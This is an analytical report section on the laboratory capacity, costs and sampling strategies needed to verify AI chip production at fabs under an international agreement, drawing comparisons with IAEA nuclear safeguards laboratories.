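In January 2026 the IAEA still ranked capacity for environmental samples among its 17 most important needs, and it proposed to replace critical instruments as well as add laboratories. Quality control of particle analysis was on the same list. In July 2025 the agency reported that Massimo Aparo, its head of safeguards, expected the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

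### What the laboratories cost

The renewal of the IAEA's Seibersdorf laboratories cost €77.16 million. Kuno, Claude and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* as the largest capital project in the agency's history. The IAEA set up the project in 2009 to replace facilities from the 1970s and completed it in December 2015. Eighteen member states covered 73% of the cost with voluntary contributions.

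The project increased capacity for nuclear material samples by more than 50%, but the number of those samples has not grown. It was about 600 a year in the 2015 fact sheet and 565 in 2023. Capacity ran short for environmental samples instead. The money was not wasted, because the old buildings needed replacing anyway and the project also extended the environmental laboratory. But a chip verification agency could make a similar mistake if it equipped itself for process analysis and then found that it mostly needed to image whole dies.

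A rough calculation gives the capital cost per sample. Seibersdorf analyses up to about 685 samples a year, consisting of nearly all 565 nuclear material samples and at most 120 environmental ones. If the renewed laboratories last 20 years:

€77.16 million ÷ (20 × 685) ≈ €5,600 per sample

The lifetime is an assumption, and the total includes security and power work for the site. Even so, the microscope alone cost about $73,000 per large AI die in the earlier estimate, more than ten times as much.

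Running costs are harder to isolate. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, but this also covers inspections, cameras and seals. Member states pay for some of the laboratory work themselves. The UK has two laboratories in the network, at Preston and Aldermaston. UKNNL (2026), which runs the Preston laboratory, values the UK's support for IAEA safeguards at more than £5 million between 2021 and 2024, or about £1.7 million a year. That figure covers the whole support programme, in which the UK government lists routine sample analysis as one of more than 35 tasks.

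This arrangement is cheap for the agency but makes it dependent on donors. Member states agreed to keep the 2026 budget at its 2025 level in euros, without adjusting for inflation. The regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements increasingly rely on donated money and equipment. A chip verification agency funded this way might have to ask governments for every new microscope, including governments whose fabs it inspected.

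### Why a code cannot hide a die

Some of this procedure would work for chips, but coding the samples would hide less. A swipe gives a laboratory only indirect clues to its origin, whereas a die's layout identifies the product and often the company that made it, as TechInsights showed with the Kirin 9000s. A code could still hide which wafer a die came from and whether inspectors had a particular suspicion about it.

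Rival countries would find it much harder to share a network of laboratories if the samples weren't anonymous. China and the US both have laboratories that can analyse coded swipes from anywhere in the world, but neither would want the other's laboratories to photograph every layer of its best AI chip.

Dies would therefore fit better into the system for nuclear material samples, most of which stay in the agency's own laboratory. A joint laboratory at the fab, like the one at Rokkasho, would protect secrets even better, since neither the dies nor the images would have to leave the site. But it would need its own microscopes and delayering equipment, which would be idle for much of the year at a fab that made few AI chips.

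### Duplicates, blind tests and screening

Duplicate samples would work better with dies than with swipes. Two swipes of the same surface pick up different particles, so honest laboratories can get different results. Dies from the same wafer rarely differ, so a disagreement would usually mean that one laboratory had made a mistake. However, analyzing a duplicate of each sample doubles the tool-days.

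Blind tests of a laboratory could cost almost nothing, because the laboratory would not have to image any extra dies. The Bochum team tested its method by changing the design files instead of the chips, and an agency could do the same during a real inspection. It would change a few cells in the file before giving it to the laboratory, then check whether the laboratory reported them. Any other confirmed mismatch would be a real difference between the chip and its declared design. The agency would get a running estimate of how often the laboratory missed changes, which the agency needs to calculate the sample size.

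This works only if the laboratory cannot obtain the original file. If the fab's customer or an intelligence service leaked it, the laboratory could find the planted changes with a computer in seconds.

Screening would save the most time. A laboratory could image only the lowest layer of each die, as the Bochum team did, before deciding whether to continue. With 2 nm pixels, this layer takes a multi-beam SEM about 3.5 days, compared with 22 for the whole stack. If one die in ten went on to the full analysis:

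3.5 + 0.1 × (22 − 3.5) ≈ 5.4 tool-days per die

One microscope working 300 days a year could then screen about 56 dies and fully image five or six of them, instead of fully imaging 13.6. Inspectors would have to randomly choose some of the dies for full analysis, because the lowest layer does not show changes to the wiring.

### What one sample can reveal

One swipe sample can reveal more about a site than one die can. Particles spread through a building and stay there for years, so a cloth may pick up traces of work done in another room long before the inspection, and inspectors don't need to find the uranium itself. A forbidden chip leaves no such trace on the other chips in a fab, so the 600 environmental samples a year are a poor guide to how many dies inspectors would need.

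### Qualifying a chip laboratory

A chip verification agency would also have to qualify its laboratories, which could take longer than building them. SemiAnalysis set up its laboratory in about 18 months, while qualifying a laboratory for nuclear samples takes two to five years. If both steps took as long for a new chip laboratory, it would start inspection work three and a half to six and a half years after the decision to build it.

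The agency could shorten this by testing a laboratory's methods while the laboratory was still installing equipment, or by starting with process analysis, which several commercial laboratories already do well. Full-chip work could take longer to approve because no laboratory has published a complete extraction of a large AI die at a recent node to serve as a reference. The IAEA can test a candidate laboratory on materials with a known composition and compare its results with those of experienced laboratories.

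## One year of fab inspections compared with laboratory capacity

Suppose inspectors collect 299 large AI dies in a year, which gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one bad die if 1% of output breaks the rules. The number of machines they need is:

instruments = samples × tool-days per sample ÷ working days per instrument per year

The cost of each sample is:

cost = tool-days × cost per tool-day + staff hours × wage + computing

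The first formula applies to each kind of machine separately, so a laboratory may need many more delayering machines than microscopes.

### Hourly rates at university laboratories

The earlier estimates used a rental rate of €100 an hour for an ordinary SEM, but universities' published rates vary widely. The University of Florida's *Equipment Rates* lists one SEM at $216.30 an hour for companies, $95.80 for other universities and government agencies, and $63.90 for its own researchers. After eight hours, these rates fall by about three quarters. The University of Utah's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) lists half price for overnight use. The University of North Texas charges between $44 and $285 for the same SEM, apparently depending on the customer. In the University of Oregon's *Fiscal Year 2027 (July '26–June '27) Rates*, electron microscopy costs companies $300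 to $602 an hour without a technician.

| University | Hourly rate for companies | Cost of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| University of Utah | $90 by day, $45 overnight | $1,440, if 16 hours count as overnight |
| University of Florida | $216.30 for eight hours, then $63.85 | $2,750 |
| University of North Texas | $285 | $6,840 |
| University of Oregon | from $300 | $7,200 |

The earlier figure of €2,400 a day is therefore reasonable but towards the low end. Florida's own researchers pay only $767 for 24 hours. That rate is probably closest to the cost of running a microscope already bought, since universities usually set internal rates to cover their expenses. Florida limits runs on this microscope to 24 hours, so an agency could not rent it for a scan lasting weeks.

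None of the four lists a multi-beam SEM, so its daily cost has to come from the purchase price. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, give about $4 million for a 61-beam model, so the earlier assumption of $5 million over five years seems reasonable for a newer one. If service and power cost a tenth of the price each year:

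$5 million ÷ 1,500 days + $500,000 ÷ 300 days = $5,000 per tool-day

### The inputs

The least certain input on the machine side is the speed of a multi-beam SEM over a whole year. At the speed ZEISS advertises, its 91-beam model images one layer of a large AI die with 4 nm pixels in about a day.

Collins and colleagues report that a 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human brain, in slices 33 nm thick and with 4 nm pixels. That is about 30,000 mm² of surface, or 93 mm² a day. At this pace, one layer of a large AI die would take 8.6 days, and the whole 13-layer stack, with its mix of pixel sizes, would take about 224 days instead of the 22 calculated from the maker's data rate. A chip laboratory would probably be faster, because the brain run used an older model of microscope and had to handle thousands of slices. The estimates below use both the maker's rate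 and the speed of the brain run.

Delayering 13 layers would take 96 tool-days, the middle of the range calculated from the older ion-beam method. No price list covers the wide argon beam used on the 10 nm chip. The nearest equivalent is an SEM with a plasma ion beam, which the University of Florida rents to companies at about $3,200 for 24 hours.

The figures for computing costs also come from brain mapping. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing brain-mapping technology, estimates that imaging a mouse brain would cost $300 million, and aligning and labelling the images $800 million. If the same ratio held for chips, computing for a full extraction would cost about $300,000. About $14,000 of that would buy disks for the 1.3 petabytes from one die, at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues give.

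| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per year | 299 | Calculated |
| Working days per instrument | 300 | Assumed |
| Multi-beam imaging, whole stack | 22 to 224 tool-days | Calculated from the maker's rate and a measured brain scan |
| Multi-beam imaging, one layer at 4 nm | 1 to 8.6 tool-days | Calculated from the same two sources |
| Delayering, whole stack | 96 tool-days | Calculated from a measured rate on a 65 nm chip |
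| Thinning for a one-layer comparison | 1 tool-day | Assumed |
| Coarse scan on an ordinary SEM | 2.9 tool-days | Calculated from a measured scan of a 45 nm chip |
| Multi-beam SEM | $5,000 per tool-day | Assumed, using a published price as a guide |
| Delayering or thinning machine | $3,200 per tool-day | Calculated from a published hourly rate |
| Ordinary SEM | $2,750 per tool-day | Calculated from a published hourly rate |
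| Staff time per die | 2,000 hours (full), 300 (one layer), 20 (coarse scan) | Assumed |
| Wage, including overheads | $100 an hour | Assumed |
| Computing per die | $300,000 (full), $13,000 (one layer) | Calculated from brain-mapping costs |

The assumed wage is within the range the universities charge for a technician, about $50 to $164 an hour. About 700 of the 2,000 hours for a full extraction would go to running the delayering machines, if one operator could watch four at once. The other 1,300 hours are a guess at how long analysts would need to correct the software's mistakes and interpret the circuit.

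### Three ways to inspect 299 dies

In the first scenario, every die gets full extraction. If the finest layer needs 1 nm pixels and each beam spends 2 µs on a pixel, that layer alone takes 254 tool-days:

299 × 254 ÷ 300 ≈ 253 multi-beam microscopes

Buying them would cost almost $1.3 billion. The whole stack would need about 1,100 microscopes if its four lowest layers were all this fine. With 2 nm pixels for those layers and larger ones above, the laboratory would need 22 microscopes at the maker's rate or 223 at the brain-mapping pace. At the maker's rate, each die would cost:

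22 × $5,000 + 96 × $3,200 + 2,000 × $100 + $300,000 ≈ $917,000

In the second scenario, the laboratory exposes only the lowest layer of each die, images it with 4 nm pixels and compares it with the design file. This costs about $51,000 per die at the maker's rate, including $30,000 for staff time. At the speed Puschner and colleagues measured for the 28 nm chip, 299 large dies would occupy about 1,250 ordinary SEMs for a year. Their one-layer method would therefore not scale on the kind of microscope they used, although they describe it as scalable to large chips.

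In the third scenario, every die gets a coarse scan with 65 nm pixels, and five are followed up with full extraction. Each scan costs about $10,000 and shows the die's floorplan. Acid removes the wiring before the scan, so each full extraction would have to use a second die from the same wafer.

| | Full extraction of all 299 | One layer of all 299 | Coarse scan of all 299, full extraction of five |
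|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam SEMs | 22 to 223 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 4 |
| Delayering or thinning machines | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary SEMs | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Full-time staff | 330 | 50 | 9 |
| Cost per year | $270 million to $580 million | $15 million to $27 million | $8 million to $13 million |
| Last sample to last report | 7 to 15 months | 3 to 4 weeks | About a week for the scans, 7 to 15 months for the five |

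The turnaround for full extraction is based on four analysts spending eight weeks on each die after the machines have finished, with no die waiting in a queue. A laboratory that kept a single microscope busy for 299 of its 300 working days would fall behind after the first breakdown, so the second scenario needs at least two microscopes. The small laboratory in the third scenario would also need a few more than nine people, because watching even one delayering machine day and night takes five.

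The table leaves out spoiled dies, which would add 12.5% to the tool-days for full extraction if 20% failed halfway through.

A proposal published by the British research charity Wellcome provides a rough check on the third scenario. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge asked for £15.2 million, or about $20 million, for a brain-mapping laboratory built around the UK's first multi-beam SEM. The request included preparation equipment, supporting instruments and data storage. Spread over five years, it comes to $4 million a year, close to the third scenario's $4.5 million for instruments at the maker's rate.

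The cheaper scenarios also provide less assurance. With 299 one-layer comparisons, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching added or replaced cells only if the software recognises them every time. They would miss any change confined to the wiring. The coarse scan has the same chance of catching a large extra block but would miss a change to a few cells. The coarse scan may still be enough for an agreement that only stops chips from improving, which is what Scher proposed teardowns for.

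### Which inputs matter most

Imaging settings have the largest effect on the number of microscopes needed. Full extraction of all 299 dies takes 22 microscopes at the most favourable settings and about 1,100 at the least favourable, a 50-fold difference. The yearly cost rises proportionally less, from about $270 million to $1.9 billion, because the costs of delayering, staff and computing stay the same.

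Correcting errors could affect cost even more. In brain mapping, people have to check and repair the connections that software traces through the images. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that this might take about 100,000 person-years for a whole mouse brain with today's technology. E11 Bio estimates that this work makes up more than 95% of the total cost, but it has a reason to emphasise the problem because it is developing a method to reduce the work. If staff time also made up 95% of the cost of a full extraction, each die would cost about $14 million and the first scenario more than $4 billion a year.

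Chips should need much less correction than brains. They consist of repeated cells, their wires run in straight lines, and inspectors may have a design file. The 299 dies would also come from a limited number of products. Once analysts had extracted the circuit from one die of a product, they could compare the others with it and look only at the differences. With 13 products, they would have to interpret 13 circuits instead of 299. This would save staff time, but they would still have to delayer and image every die.

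The number of instruments and the cost rise in proportion to sample size, so taking 299 dies from each of the 13 products would multiply both by 13. One-layer comparison would then cost $200 million to $350 million a year, about as much as full extraction of a single worldwide sample.

Errors in the other inputs matter less. If the multi-beam SEM cost twice as much, a full extraction at the maker's rate would cost 12% more. Delayering twice as fast would cut the cost of the extraction by 17% and reduce the number of delayering machines from 96 to 48.

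### Compared with existing laboratories and chip sales

No existing laboratory is close to the capacity needed for the first scenario. The 330 staff would outnumber the roughly 250 engineers and technicians in GlobalFoundries' analytical laboratories. One fine layer would require 253 microscopes, more than a hundred times as many as a major US project uses to map part of the mouse brain. That project relies on two 91-beam SEMs, one at Harvard and one at Princeton, according to Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning*. Collins and colleagues estimate that building and maintaining facilities with hundreds of electron microscopes would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

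The second and third scenarios would need about as much capacity as a single new laboratory. One-layer comparison would need about 50 people, fewer than TechInsights employs. The five full extractions would need only a few machines, though no laboratory has yet published a full extraction.

The first scenario would cost more than the roughly €171 million a year that the IAEA spends on nuclear verification worldwide. But Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year. Even at the slower imaging pace, a year of full extractions would cost less than 0.15% of four such quarters' revenue. This revenue includes complete systems as well as chips, so the cost would be a somewhat larger share of chip sales alone.

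If the cost were spread over the 15 million large AI dies that fabs made in 2025, the first scenario would add $18 to $38 per die and the third would add less than a dollar. For comparison, a B300, which has two dies, sells for about $43,000.

### When the report arrives too late

An agency could examine all 299 dies a year and still learn of a violation too late to stop it. If 1% of 15 million dies break the rules, the fab makes 12,500 bad dies a month. Inspectors who spread 299 samples over the year would take about four months, on average, to pick a bad one. A full extraction would take another seven months, and by then the fab would have made almost 140,000 bad dies, more than the 100,000 chips at the top of Baker's range for a serious violation.

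Comparing only one layer would reduce the number to about 60,000. Most of the remaining delay is the time before inspectors happen to sample a bad die, so a faster laboratory would help little. To shorten the delay, inspectors would need to take more samples.

The harm from a late report also depends on whether anyone knows where the chips went. Under the controls that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored facility, where the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. A report seven months late would then still be useful, because inspectors could find the chips and have them switched off. Without tracking, many would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has traced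 only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

Another option is to store new chips until the laboratory has finished. Baker suggests a minimum holding period for a different purpose, to stop facilities from claiming they have just shipped the chips inspectors ask to see. Based on Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, holding AI chips for three weeks would tie up about $25 billion of stock. If financing cost 8% a year, the hold would cost $2 billion annually, several times the cost of examining all 299 dies by full extraction. A seven-month hold would cost about $20 billion a year, and the chips would lose value as newer models appeared. These figures use sale prices, so the manufacturer's own financing cost would be lower, but buyers would also lose the use of the chips during the hold.

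Detecting a violation years late is sometimes soon enough. According to Baker, the US accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Five years after the first accusation, Russia had reportedly still deployed fewer than 100. A fab working at the rate above would make 100 bad dies much faster, in about six hours.

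### Keeping duplicates in sealed storage

Inspectors could also take more dies than the laboratory can examine and seal the rest in storage. If they later received intelligence that made them suspect a fab, they could retrieve dies it made in the relevant month. With a better microscope, the laboratory might also find something in an old die that it could not have seen when inspectors collected it.

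A large archive would cost little, because inspectors could mostly take dies that had failed the fab's electrical tests. If they kept one die from each of the roughly 345,000 AI wafers of 2025, the silicon would take up about a fifth of a cubic metre. Trays and seals would add to that, but a small secure room could hold the archive.

It would also help inspectors measure a violation. Suppose the laboratory finds a forbidden block in one die, and the fab switched to the forbidden design at some point and kept using it. Inspectors could examine a die from the middle of the year, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on. About 19 one-layer comparisons would identify the first bad wafer among 345,000. Inspectors would need many more if the fab had switched back and forth.

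Storing dies would be most useful in the first years of an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year, whereas building and qualifying a laboratory might take three and a half to six and a half years. Inspectors could start collecting dies immediately. A fab operator who cheated in the first year would know that the evidence was in storage and that a laboratory would later be able to analyze it.

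The archive would be an attractive target for theft or tampering because it would contain the layout of every important AI chip. Each party would want its own lock on the door, and neither would want the dies stored in the other's territory. Stored dies could prove that a violation had happened, but they would not stop the chips from being used in the meantime, so a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage within months might not care what a laboratory found three years later.

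### Can full extraction become routine?

A sceptic can make a good case that full extraction will never be a routine part of inspection. Each die occupies machines for months, and one mistake can ruin it. Every new node requires new recipes and retrained software, so laboratories have to keep improving just to maintain their pace. In Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), only the highest assurance level includes destructive testing, and that level also requires continuous auditing and deliberate attacks on the verification methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even ordinary physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

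The table supports the sceptic's claim for all 299 dies. Even at the maker's imaging rate, the laboratory would need 96 delayering machines and more specialists than GlobalFoundries has. But "never" is too strong for smaller numbers. If inspectors could confirm that the fab used only approved masks, they would need only two to five dies of each of 13 products, or 26 to 65 a year. At the maker's rate, fully extracting 26 dies would take two multi-beam SEMs and nine delayering machines, and would cost about $24 million. At the brain-mapping pace, it would take 20 microscopes and cost about $50 million.

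Governments could probably afford the capacity they needed, but money would not immediately provide hundreds of trained people or a proven method. States that considered advanced AI a threat to their security would be unlikely to refuse to pay $38 per die, and even the most expensive estimate in the table is tiny compared with chip sales. States have paid for large verification systems before, and a guaranteed order for 20 or 200 microscopes would give manufacturers a reason to expand production. However, a government that signed a contract for 299 full extractions a year would not know how many hours of correction they required until somebody had completed one on a large AI die.

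A few full analyses might be enough to deter cheating, because a fab could not know which dies the laboratory would choose. How well this works depends on the violation. If a fab changed the wiring in 1% of its dies, five full analyses would have only a 5% chance of including one of them, so to be deterred, the fab's owner would have to fear a penalty about 20 times as large as the expected gain. If the fab changed every die of one of its 13 products, and inspectors fully analysed five different products each year, they would have a 38% chance of catching the violation in the first year and a 77% chance over three years, provided the laboratory recognised the change.

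These odds of detection are much better for hidden features in a chip's design than for a small number of special dies. For $20 million to $36 million a year, an agency could combine the second and third scenarios, comparing one layer of all 299 dies and fully extracting five, which would require two to 13 multi-beam SEMs. The one-layer comparisons would catch many of the rare changes that five full extractions would probably miss, and the full extractions would somewhat deter a fab from changing only the wiring. Inspectors could keep the choice of dies unpredictable by drawing lots after the dies had left the fab.

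The nuclear record offers some support for deterrence. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never tried, but neither case shows that inspections deterred the state. Iraq dropped its plan after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed, and Yugoslavia cancelled its weapons programme before attempting a diversion.

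States may also have cheated at undeclared sites because inspectors were watching the declared ones. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and Baker found that in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret today, and they expect this to remain true for several years. A government that wanted forbidden chips would therefore probably have to make them in a fab that inspectors already visit.
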